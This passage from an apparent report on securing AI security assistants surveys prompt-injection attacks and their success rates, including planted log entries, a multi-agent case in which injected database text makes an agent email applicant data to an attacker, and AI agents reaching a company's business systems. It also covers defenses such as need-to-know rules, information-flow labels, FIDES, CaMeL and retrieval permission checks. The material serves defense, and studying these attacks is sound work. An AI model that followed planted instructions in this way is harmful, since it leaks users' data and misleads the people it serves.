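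Cleaning the logs before the model sees them may be more promising. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a survey from November 2026, describes an experiment in which planted records led operations agents to damage their own systems. The survey reports that cleaning the records in a way that accounted for their structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. This defense needs testing against attackers who know how it works. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that new attacks have easily beaten defenses that once reported an attack success rate of zero.

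*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of defenses. It tested 19 models with full command-line access on 40 realistic jobs, with hostile instructions hidden in files, settings and program output. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, and newer models were not always safer. They succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, which often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate step in the job, and 12.6% of the time against GPT-5.4. Jobs involving security were no safer than the rest, and on one of them the attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time.

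The researchers then tried defenses on a harder set of jobs and attacks, where attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without defenses. Explicitly warning the model not to follow instructions in outside material cut that rate to 14.3%. Marking where each piece of outside text began and ended cut it to about 26%. Two separate guard models, which screen text for the main model, left it at around 44%. The warnings added almost no overhead, but while one model completed more of its ordinary jobs with them, Gemma 3 12B's completion rate fell by 17 percentage points.

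The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models running inside two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22% worked again. A security team therefore can't judge its own risk from a comparison of models. It has to test the assistant it bought, with its own connectors and settings.

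Success rates were lower in a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with AI companies and government institutes. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and an attack had to both work and stay hidden from the user. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

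Even a 0.5% attack success rate is high for a system that reads what strangers send it. If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 140 attempts, and a public website can receive far more hostile requests than that in a day. This estimate overstates the attacker's chances, because the participants could see the conversation, knew exactly which action to aim for, and got immediate feedback, whereas someone writing into a company's logs usually can't see the conversation or the result. Each failed attempt also leaves a record that defenders could find, although text that passes for an error report won't be easy to spot.

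### What each route exposes, and what the assistant adds

| Route | What the outsider needs | What it can expose | What exists without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database (Lilli) | A flaw in the application or its API | All users' conversations, the index and the prompts, at once | The original documents, in their usual places |
| Connectors (Drift) | A way into the place that holds the tokens | Whatever the tokens open, possibly at many organizations | The same risk from any other connected software |
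| Text (EchoLeak, planted log entries) | An email address or a public service | What the assistant gathers for a question, and the truth of its answer | The hostile text, which no model acts on |

Only the text route exists because of the assistant. Without an assistant, a hostile note in a log can mislead a person who reads it, but it can't make the log store search for other documents. The flaw at McKinsey was an old kind, but the assistant had created much of the data reachable through it, including the conversations and a second copy of the firm's research. With connectors, the assistant mostly increases their number and breadth, since a tool that investigates attacks needs tokens for more systems than a tool that collects sales leads.

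The routes also differ in how much an outsider gets at a time. A database flaw or a set of stolen tokens can expose everything in minutes. Planted text usually exposes only what the assistant has fetched for one question, unless the model also follows an instruction to search for more. But the assistant searches with the permissions of whoever asked the question, so planted text can still expose a lot when that person is a senior analyst.

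Storing no data would close the database route, and using the analyst's sign-in for every connection would remove most of the stored tokens. Neither change would protect against planted text. To keep planted text from sending data out, a team can prevent the assistant from displaying links, loading images or contacting outside addresses. It can also require a person's approval before the assistant changes anything, as Shah recommends. A stricter design tracks which text came from outsiders and limits what the assistant may do after reading it.

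None of these measures helps much when the planted text is meant only to make the assistant call an attack harmless. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the log fields behind any such verdict and having a person review its advice on serious alerts. Older rule-based alarms are useful here because they do not interpret the text. The alert that exposed Cloudflare's intruder in 2023 went off because an account had joined an administrator group, and no wording in a log entry would have stopped the alert.

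## What does need-to-know require, and what does it cost?

An outsider who exploits planted text, stolen tokens or a flawed database gets roughly what the assistant could read at the time. An organization can shrink that loss by letting the assistant read less. Armies and intelligence agencies have long limited people's access in the same way, under the rule of need to know, which lets people see only the information their task requires, whatever their rank. A general with the highest clearance may not see a submarine's patrol route unless the general's work involves that submarine.

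The rule has a price, since the one person who could have made sense of a document may never see it.

### Least privilege and the formal models

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to software design in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of their eight principles is least privilege, under which every program and user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." They give military need to know as an example. The principle is meant to guard against mistakes as well as spies, since a program with few privileges does little damage when it goes wrong. They also advised designers to share as little machinery as possible between users, because anything many people use can carry information from one to another. An assistant that a whole department consults is a large piece of shared machinery, so it carries this risk.

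Two years earlier, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation had written precise access rules for the US Air Force. In their model, every document and every running program has a label with a level, such as secret or top secret, and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. A program may read a document only if the program's label dominates the document's. It may write to a document only if the document's label dominates its own. The usual shorthand is "no read up, no write down."

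The ban on writing to a lower classification level guards against software that acts without its user's knowledge. Suppose a colonel runs a text editor that someone has tampered with. The editor has the colonel's clearance, and it copies whatever it opens into a file that a clerk can read. The clerk can then see the secret without anyone breaking the reading rule. Bell and LaPadula aimed the writing rule at programs because they could trust a cleared person not to pass secrets on. A language model that follows instructions hidden in an email behaves much like the tampered editor, so this 1970s rule fits it well.

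Kenneth Biba reversed these rules to apply them to trust. *SPA* (2026), a design for AI agents that keep memory between tasks, states that low-trust data should not influence actions that need trustworthy input. For example, an outsider's email may be public and still be a bad reason to change a firewall rule.

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989), written with financial advisers in mind, makes access also depend on what a person has already read. A new consultant may open any client's files. After reading one bank's files, the consultant may no longer open those of competing banks but may still open an oil company's. The rule for writing is stricter. A consultant who can read the confidential files of both the bank and the oil company may not write to either, because the bank's secrets could end up in the oil company's files, where a colleague who advises the oil company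 and a rival bank could read them. Firms that run security for several competing customers have the same problem if one assistant serves them all.

### When harmless facts add up to a secret

Labels on individual documents don't cover secrets that emerge only when the documents are combined. US Executive Order 13526 (2009) allows "classification by compilation", in which officials classify a collection of unclassified items because together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that is sensitive enough to classify and that the items do not reveal separately. The US government made a similar argument in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to classified papers, but the government argued that the danger lay partly in bringing together concepts that nobody had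 published together. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

Defensive knowledge contains many such combinations. A wiki page might list the payroll servers, a shared calendar might show that one person covers the last weekend of each month, and an old ticket might mention that payroll alerts go to a mailbox nobody reads on Sundays. Many employees can reasonably see each of these, but an intruder who had all three would know where and when to work unnoticed.

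Nobody can label all such combinations in advance. Cloudflare's 194,100 wiki pages make about 18.8 billion possible pairs, before counting groups of three. A reviewer could only look at combinations as they arise. Before assistants, they arose slowly, because someone had to read several pages and think about them.

### Why an assistant strains the rule

Least privilege suits a program with one job. A backup program has to read certain files and write them to one place, so an administrator can grant exactly that access. An assistant's job changes with each question, and in an investigation the analyst doesn't know what the next step will need. The easy solution is to give the assistant access to everything any investigation might need. If ten analysts each use three of a company's twelve systems, an assistant that serves all ten may end up with access to all twelve.

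Running each query under the analyst's own permissions avoids much of this, provided the filter works. But it doesn't prevent compilation, because the analyst was entitled to every piece. It also doesn't separate the parts of the assistant that users share, such as memory. If an analyst with access to a sealed investigation corrects the assistant, and the assistant saves the correction to shared memory, colleagues outside the investigation may see the effects in their own sessions.

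Human staff also use judgment about what to reveal. An engineer who knows about an unannounced break-in can answer a question about server capacity without mentioning it. A model may do this most of the time, but the evidence on prompt injection suggests that an organization shouldn't depend on a model's discretion when someone is trying to get around it.

### Separate assistants for separate teams

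The simplest way to build compartments is to give each team its own assistant, with its own index, connectors and memory. The malware team's assistant can't reveal the network team's diagrams because it has never had access to them. An intruder who takes over one assistant gets that team's knowledge. This approach also removes the need to track which document each sentence came from.

As with separate encryption keys, giving each team its own assistant makes questions that cross teams harder to answer. A person can carry one team's answer to another team's assistant, which is slow, or the assistants can exchange messages, which opens a path between the compartments.

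*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analyzes this trade-off by looking at how agents connect to one another, without running any language models. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them whenever the data moves. With more agents, strict labels spread less widely, but the number of connections to watch can grow with the square of the number of agents. Five agents that can all talk to each other have 10 connections, and 20 agents have 190. The checks blocked less useful work when sensitive tools were confined to particular agents. That favors a few assistants, with the most dangerous access in one or two of them, over an assistant for every team.

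### A label for the session

The alternative is a single assistant whose session takes on the combined restrictions of everything it has read. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) define a label as the set of people allowed to read the material. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, text based on both may go only to Ben and Carla. Reading more documents can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it.

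Suppose a security analyst asks the assistant to summarize a public advisory about a flaw in the company's remote access software. Anyone may read the advisory, so there is no limit on who may see the session's output. In the same session, the analyst then opens a ransomware response plan that only five of the company's 600 employees, including the analyst, may read. From then on, anything the session produces may go only to those five.

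| Where the assistant might write | Who can read it | After the advisory alone | After the sealed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's screen | The analyst | Yes | Yes |
| Notes attached to the plan | The five | Yes | Yes |
| The security team's chat channel | 40 people | Yes | No |
| An ordinary IT ticket | All 600 employees | Yes | No |
| The assistant's shared memory | Every analyst | Yes | No |
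| A web search | The search company | Yes | No |

The rule blocks some harmless writing. After the session has read the plan, the assistant can't post "install the new version" to the team's channel, even though that advice came from the public advisory. The software can detect that the model has read both texts, but it can't reliably determine which one a given sentence came from. The analyst can avoid this by posting the summary before opening the plan, or by using separate sessions for the two. The analyst can also type the advice by hand, because the rule, like Bell and LaPadula's, doesn't control what people say themselves.

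Each additional sealed file opened in a session can further restrict who may see the output. If the analyst opens an investigation file that only two of the five may read, the session's output may go only to those two. After one more file, perhaps only the analyst may see it, and the assistant can no longer help write a report for anyone else.

The advisory also raises a question of trust, because outsiders wrote it. Costa and colleagues describe a rule under which an agent may take consequential actions only if nothing untrusted has influenced the choice. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the assistant from editing the sealed plan after reading the advisory, even though the secrecy rule allows the edit. A security analyst's session could be labeled both untrusted and secret, the most restricted combination, within two questions.

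A session label doesn't solve compilation, because it rates a combination as no more secret than its most secret part. The payroll page, the calendar and the old ticket are all open to staff, so a summary of the three would be labelled open to staff too. An organization could add rules for pairs known to be dangerous, but these would miss less obvious combinations. For example, a rule could send any answer that combines unfixed flaws with the names of people who can log in to the response team alone.

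### FIDES and CaMeL

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, is designed to keep a session's label from becoming stricter so quickly. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the session's, FIDES puts it in a named slot that the main model can't read. The model can still use the slot by name, for instance by telling the email program to send the contents of slot 3 to a colleague, and the software checks the label before it sends anything. If the task depends on what the slot contains, the main model can send a question to a second model that has no tools, which reads the text and puts its answer in another slot.

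An organization can also let the main model see an answer if the answer's format is narrow enough. In the ransomware example, the second model could read the plan and reply only yes or no to "Does the plan say to shut off remote access?" One such answer reveals very little, but twenty can distinguish more than a million possibilities, enough to identify a six-digit code. The policy should therefore also limit the number of questions per session.

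FIDES controls where text goes but not what an onlooker can infer from the assistant's behavior, a gap that Costa and colleagues acknowledge. If the assistant reads the plan and then orders 200 spare laptops, the order contains no sealed text, but the purchasing department may guess what is going on. Blocking every such inference would stop the assistant from doing most things after it had read anything secret.

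Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat programs, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without checks, 152 planted instructions succeeded against the ordinary agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against any of the agents, but the checks left more tasks unfinished. The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

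| Setting | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 10.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 43.8 | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Chat (Slack) | 42.9 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent finished 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES finished 50%. Travel is an exception because the policy allowed many travel tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

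Turning on the checks lowered FIDES's score by 4.5 points in the office tasks but by 16.2 in chat, where the agent far more often had to read something before it could decide what to do. Investigating an alert consists almost entirely of such work. In this test, though, FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was secret. The results therefore reflect the performance lost by distrusting outside text more than the performance lost by sealing compartments, which none of these studies measured separately.

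CaMeL, which Google DeepMind developed with university researchers, builds on a design by the developer Simon Willison and fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside text. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, handles the outside text. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may receive it, and can refuse a step on that basis. Planted text can change the contents of a summary but can't add a step to the program. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

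*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports a larger drop in task completion. It tested CaMeL's published software on the same 97 harmless tasks, and CaMeL completed only 29, against 59 for SecureClaw. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The 30% completion rate is probably a low estimate, because a rival has little reason to tune a competitor's system and CaMeL depends heavily on how well the underlying model writes programs for data it has not seen.

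Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had more reason to be fair to CaMeL, since one of its designers worked on their study, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* They tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegated to four specialists. It lowered task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The test had no rules about who may receive what, so an organization that added secrecy rules would have to expect further losses.

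Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a weakness relevant to organizations that give each team its own assistant. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as coming from its user, so it emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

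Sending instructions and data through separate channels fixed this. Across five models, planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent individually, and never with the separate channels. The separate channels caused an additional average loss of 3.2 points. Two teams that buy protected assistants from different vendors and let them exchange messages in plain English would still have the original problem.

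### Loosening the labels

Later designs try to recover some of the lost work. *Sightline* (2026) addresses label creep, in which a session collects strict labels from material that never affected its output. Sightline estimates which inputs influenced each step and drops the labels of the rest. In tests on AgentDojo, it removed clearly more unnecessary labels than six of seven other methods, and none of 34 attack attempts got past a rule against acting on untrusted text. It still mistakenly dropped the labels of a few attacks. With a sealed plan, one wrong estimate could send the plan's contents to 600 people.

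*APPA* (2026) keeps the labels strict, but when a check blocks a step, the software searches for another way forward that the policy permits, so the agent doesn't have to stop. This seems better suited to sealed material, because the organization decides in advance which exceptions to allow.

An analyst's agent also runs commands, so labels protect little if they disappear when data passes through a command line. *Flowsh* (2026) extends label tracking to the command line. Runs took 25% longer on general knowledge tasks and 34% longer on technical ones, which is tolerable for most investigations. *Flowsh* also cautions that blocking a step without a way to ask for approval can stop harmless work, so any real deployment will need a person who can approve blocked steps.

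### The case for sharing

The best-known criticism of need to know comes from the US 9/11 Commission, whose 2004 report recommended replacing need to know with "need to share." The commission argued that agencies punished staff for disclosing too much but rarely rewarded them for sharing, so information stayed where it was collected.

The 9/11 Commission gives the example of Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The CIA knew by January 2000 that he was a suspected al-Qaeda member with a US visa, but nobody put him on a watchlist until August 2001. That month an FBI agent investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS *Cole* asked to join the search for him. Colleagues refused because they believed the rules barred sharing intelligence with criminal investigators. The commission concluded that they had misunderstood the rules and that the agent could have helped.

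Restrictions can therefore do more harm than intended, because people who are unsure of a rule tend to apply it too strictly. Someone who writes an incident plan will face questions if it leaks, but probably won't hear about an investigation that stalled for lack of it. The effect is harder to see with an assistant, because it gives a less complete answer when it lacks a document. An analyst who receives "no known incidents on this server" can't tell whether nothing has happened or the relevant file is sealed. The assistant could report that it has left something out, but in some cases the existence of a sealed investigation is itself secret.

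Wide sharing has also led to leaks. The State Department put diplomatic cables on a network that the military also used, and in 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 250,000 of them to WikiLeaks. The department then cut the connection. Manning had legitimate access, so better passwords would not have prevented the leak.

Delay is also harmful during a break-in. If an analyst needs twenty minutes to get permission to see a network diagram, an intruder as fast as Storm-2949 may have finished by then. The people who most need sealed plans in the first hour are often on the night shift, with the least seniority and the fewest colleagues to ask.

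### Emergency access with a second person

Organizations that compartmentalize information usually also have a way around the restrictions. Hospitals call theirs "breaking the glass," after the cover on a fire alarm. In an emergency, a doctor can open a patient's record without the usual permission by stating a reason, and the system logs the access for review. US health privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for reaching patient data in an emergency.

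*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg, 2006) found that staff at a Norwegian hospital used the emergency route around the normal permissions too often for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that nobody could realistically check it for misuse. If the normal permissions are too narrow, people will use the emergency route every day, and an intruder's use of it will look like everyone else's.

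Requiring a second person to approve a request makes the route slower and much harder to abuse. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended this, calling it separation of privilege and comparing it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys. An intruder with one analyst's account would also have to deceive a colleague or take over the colleague's account to get the ransomware plan from the assistant. Members of Scattered Spider join their victims' incident calls and invent employees, so the approver should confirm the request outside the chat where it arrived, for example by calling a number already on file.

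An emergency can require two kinds of exception. The first lets a new person read the plan by adding them to its list of readers, and the session's output stays as restricted as the plan. The second releases text to a wider group, such as the team's channel, which moves information out of the compartment for good. A company could let one on-call manager approve the first kind in seconds, but require an approver to read the exact text before a release. Without that requirement, people will approve whatever appears on the screen, a habit Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. The approval log should be stored where the assistant can't change it.

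Organizations can avoid much of the delay by preparing. When someone declares an incident, the system can open a new compartment for the response team and immediately give its members access to the relevant plans until the incident closes. The plan's owner can also write a short version in advance that lists the steps everyone must take and leaves out the reasoning and contact details. The 9/11 Commission similarly proposed that agencies circulate versions of intelligence reports that many people could read. Those who needed more would ask for it, leaving a record of who had seen what.

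A company with two security staff can't always find a second person at three in the morning. It might let one person open the plan alone, with an immediate alert to the other and to the company's director. The alert will shorten the time before someone notices a theft, but it won't prevent one.

### Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026

Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced in October 2026 that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they went in through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salaries and job offers, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

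Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's agents reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It said they never reached its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with its models, and that it cut off access the same day, after its monitoring flagged some of the activity. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) adds that the exposed data included some customers' contact and account details.

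The result is what one would expect if Anthropic keeps its models and code well apart from its office software. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up, but that concerns entry from outside. Neither account establishes whether an intruder who already controlled the IT tools could have reached the code, because Cathedral says it limited itself and Anthropic ended the access within a day. The Cloudflare intrusion of 2023 is better evidence that separation works, since that intruder kept trying to get further and failed.

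Separation seems to have done little inside the business systems. A need-to-know rule would keep salaries, sales records and IT tools apart, yet one operation reached all three. The Slack messages show another weakness. A company may restrict its models to a few engineers, but those engineers discuss them in ordinary chat, which usually has far more readers. A session label would follow text that an assistant wrote, but it can't follow what people type themselves.

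Neither side mentions a defensive assistant. One that read the same IT tools and Slack would have been on the exposed side of the separation Anthropic apparently maintains, and if it also read logs from the systems that hold the models, it would have connected the two. An organization in that position could run a second assistant for its most sensitive systems, have it answer the first only in fixed forms such as yes, no or a machine's name, and require a person to approve any longer answer.

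## Do retrieval permissions keep each user to what they may see?

A need-to-know rule protects an assistant's index only if software enforces it for every question. Wikis, file stores and ticket systems keep an access control list for each document, which records who may read it. But the index contains copies of passages from those documents, and the copies have no access control list unless the people who built the index included it.

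Without permission checks, an assistant will usually show users forbidden text when they ask for it. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested this with an index of 300 artificial documents, split equally among a finance, an engineering and a legal team. When members of one team asked for another team's documents, between 98% and 100% of the requests returned at least one forbidden passage. A search ranks text by how closely it matches the question, and a confidential document may well match best. Once the software checked permissions, no request returned a forbidden passage.

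### From the access list to the model's input

In the earlier example, only the response team may read the sealed ransomware plan. The indexing program copies the plan along with its access control list, cuts the plan into passages, and attaches the list to each one.

Later, an analyst asks how the company would restore its payroll servers after an attack. The company's sign-in system confirms who the analyst is and which groups they belong to. This information has to come from that system, because anyone can type "I'm on the response team" into a question.

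The search program turns the question into an embedding and looks only for passages that have similar embeddings and whose access list includes the analyst or one of the analyst's groups. An analyst outside the response team gets nothing from the plan, however closely it matches the question.

Finally, the program checks the results against the original systems before it gives any text to the model, in case the lists have changed since it copied them. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation for a permission-checking service, describes two ways to do this. The program can check permission for each document it found, or it can fetch a list of everything the analyst may read and keep only the results on it. Checking each document works well for a search that returns twenty passages. Fetching the full list is practical for an analyst who can read a few hundred documents, but less so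 for one who can read 50,000.

The permission checks add too little delay to justify leaving them out. In Arceo and Narsing's test, they added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer.

An organization can also build a separate index for each group of readers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as strong protection for the most sensitive material, but a document shared by several groups needs several copies, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of teams. Ten teams can form 1,023 combinations of readers. The book's running example filters ordinary documents by their access lists, checks permissions again after the search, and keeps only the restricted class in a separate index. This approach would also suit a company with a few sealed incident plans and thousands of ordinary wiki pages.

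### Filtering before or after the search

A program can apply permission lists before or after it searches, and the order can greatly change how many passages a user gets. Suppose an index holds a million passages and an analyst may see 5% of them, or 50,000. If the program filters first, it searches those 50,000 and returns the best 20. If it searches the whole index, takes the best 20 and then removes the forbidden ones, and if permission is unrelated to relevance, the analyst gets one passage on average and none about 36% of the time.

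Fetching more passages before filtering can still leave too few. According to *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a program that fetches α times as many passages as it needs falls short exactly when the hidden share of what it fetched exceeds 1 − 1/α. If it fetches 400 passages to end up with 20, α is 20 and the limit is 95%. The average hidden share in this index is also 95%, so nearly half of all questions would still return fewer than 20 passages.

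Fetching 800 passages would almost eliminate the shortfall if the hidden ones were spread evenly, but they usually aren't. The closest matches to a question about restoring payroll servers are passages from the sealed plan and its owners' notes about it. The nearest 800 might all be forbidden, while a useful page that the analyst is allowed to read ranks 900th.

Arceo and Narsing tested a database that could filter only after searching, and counted how many of the best five permitted passages the search returned. It returned all of them in an index of 100 passages, 10% in an index of 1,000, and 0.2% in an index of 50,000. Nothing leaked, but users of the larger indexes got almost no answers. An analyst could easily take such a result to mean that the organization has no documents on the subject.

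Filtering results after the search can also leak. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on defenses, cites a test in which searching before checking permissions exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries, because the forbidden passages had already left the store before the check. If the program logs its search results or sends them to a second model for reordering, the forbidden text goes there too.

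Users can also learn about hidden passages from a short list of results. If the program always looks for the 20 passages that best match a question and returns only three, the user knows that the other 17 were hidden. An intruder with an ordinary employee's account could find out which subjects the company has restricted by noting which questions return few results.

Filtering first also has problems. To search quickly, large indexes follow links between similar passages instead of comparing the question with every passage, so they may miss some of the best matches. When a filter hides most of the passages, the search can run out of permitted links to follow. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites research showing that such filters break the indexes' usual accuracy. The filter also relies on copied permission lists, which may be out of date, whereas a later check can consult the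 current record. It therefore makes sense to filter first, so that the results are complete, and to check again afterward in case a permission has changed.

### The user's rights or a service account

An assistant can fetch documents from a source such as a wiki using either the rights of the analyst asking or its own service account. If it uses the analyst's rights, the wiki blocks anything the analyst couldn't open by hand. If it uses a service account, the wiki checks only that account's permissions, which may cover every document. The assistant's own software must then apply the analyst's limits, and one mistake in it can expose everything the account can read. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it has more authority than the person it is working for and can end up using that authority on their behalf.

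Even when an assistant retrieves documents with the analyst's own rights, the program that builds its index needs an account that can open every document it copies. The original system no longer controls access to those copies, so the filter has to work for every user. The analyst's own sign-in helps most when the assistant queries a live system, such as a log store, and keeps no copy.

Live queries need a different kind of check. To answer "How many times did the finance director's account fail to sign in last week?", the assistant has to write a database query and count the results, so there is no document whose access control list it could check. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, tested two agents on 21 such questions from people in four roles, using artificial business data. The agent that turned each question straight into a query broke the access policy seven times. The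 other agent first checked who was asking, and about whom, and never broke the policy. Both were right on 90% of the questions they answered, so in this small test the checks didn't make the answers less accurate.

An agent that investigates alerts overnight has no user whose permissions it could use. An administrator can give it an account with limited access for each kind of task, but its report will still combine material from several sources. The software should then check that each person who opens the report is allowed to see every source the agent used.

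### How forbidden text gets past a working filter

Most research on these defenses is encouraging, perhaps too much so. Of the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues surveyed, 108 reported that their defense improved protection. In nearly all of them, researchers tested their own defense, and only 11 papers let the attacker ask several questions and adapt to the answers. A filter can also work exactly as designed and still show people things they shouldn't see.

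A filter enforces access lists even when they are too broad. If someone opened the incident plans folder to all 600 employees years ago, the assistant will show the plans to all 600. Tests like Arceo and Narsing's can't reveal this problem because they assume that every document's label is right. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm an assistant adds by making such documents easier to find. Organizations can fix overly broad permissions by reviewing the lists before indexing, starting with documents that mention credentials or incidents and that large groups can open.

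When a permission changes, the program has to update every passage that carries the old access list. If a company restricts 10,000 wiki pages and the index has five passages from each, the program has to make 50,000 changes. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between an update to a document's record and the matching update to its embedding, and the gap grows when the system is busy. A few milliseconds hardly matter for permissions, but the delay between the wiki and the index can be much longer. If the indexing program visits the wiki once a night, someone who loses access at nine in the morning keeps it through the assistant all day, unless the program also checks permissions in the wiki itself.

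*Beyond Similarity Search* also simulated the mistakes that programmers make when the application applies the filter. Two of 1,000 queries leaked data, compared with none when the filter was built into the database. At that 0.2% rate, a security team that asked 500 questions a day would average one leak a day, though the rate depends on which mistakes the simulation included.

**Summaries and cached answers.** A member of the response team asks for a summary of the sealed plan, and the assistant stores the answer. When a colleague outside the team asks a similar question, the assistant returns the stored summary without searching, so the filter never runs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) identifies logs and monitoring systems as other places where restricted text can reach administrators who couldn't open the original. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and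 colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval and found that few stated exactly which kind of leak they were trying to prevent.

A label like the one Costa and colleagues give a session can fix this if the assistant also stores it with each answer. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* applies a similar rule to an assistant's memory. The assistant records who was present when it learned something, and uses it later only if everyone in the new conversation belongs to that group. An earlier version of the rule let no forbidden information through in 79 artificial scenarios.

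The same rule should apply to where the assistant replies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* points out that agents in shared channels check the asker's permission when they fetch material but don't check who will see the answer. When one agent passes work to another, the original user's limits have to apply to the second agent too. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) treats failures to carry over these limits as a separate problem from prompt injection, since they can happen without an attacker.

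Some assistants also use a knowledge graph, which links things such as servers, people and suppliers to the documents that mention them. The assistant first finds passages the user may read, then follows links from the names in those passages to related documents. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) found that systems could check permissions when searching for passages but not when following the links. In its example, an engineer asks what a login service depends on. A permitted document mentions the service, the graph links the service to a cloud supplier, and the supplier leads to another company's confidential incident records.

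| Documents | Queries that brought in unauthorized material | With a permission check at every link |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial business documents | 95% | 0% |
| 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron | 69.5% | 0% |
| 887 sections of US companies' annual reports | 8.5% | 0% |

No attacker had planted anything in these tests, and the passage search on its own leaked nothing. The rates differ because the leak depends on how many names the documents share. Security documents probably share many, since the same servers and administrator accounts appear in tickets, plans and logs. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Wang) found that graph systems may leak less of the original text but are much more vulnerable to extraction of names and relationships. For a security team, a relationship such as "this account can log in to that server" may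 itself be the secret.

A filter checks passages one at a time, so it can't stop the assistant from revealing restricted information by combining permitted passages. An analyst without access to a sealed investigation might still learn of it if the assistant combined one ticket about an employee's laptop going to the forensics team with another about the employee's cancelled badge.

In the closest test of this question, by Liu and colleagues, a model could read protected documents but had to avoid quoting them. A guard removed any run of eight words that matched the source, which eliminated long copied passages from the answers. An attacker who could ask three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. This model was given the forbidden text, so it was easier to attack than a model given only permitted passages. But the result shows that blocking copied wording does little to protect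 the facts.

### A language model as gatekeeper

Fixed rules need an accurate list of who may see each document, and many organizations don't have one. A language model could instead read a description such as "only the response team should see recovery details" and decide which questions to allow. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *ARBITER*. A model checks the question against the user's role, the system searches for documents that suit the role, and the model checks the answer before the user sees it.

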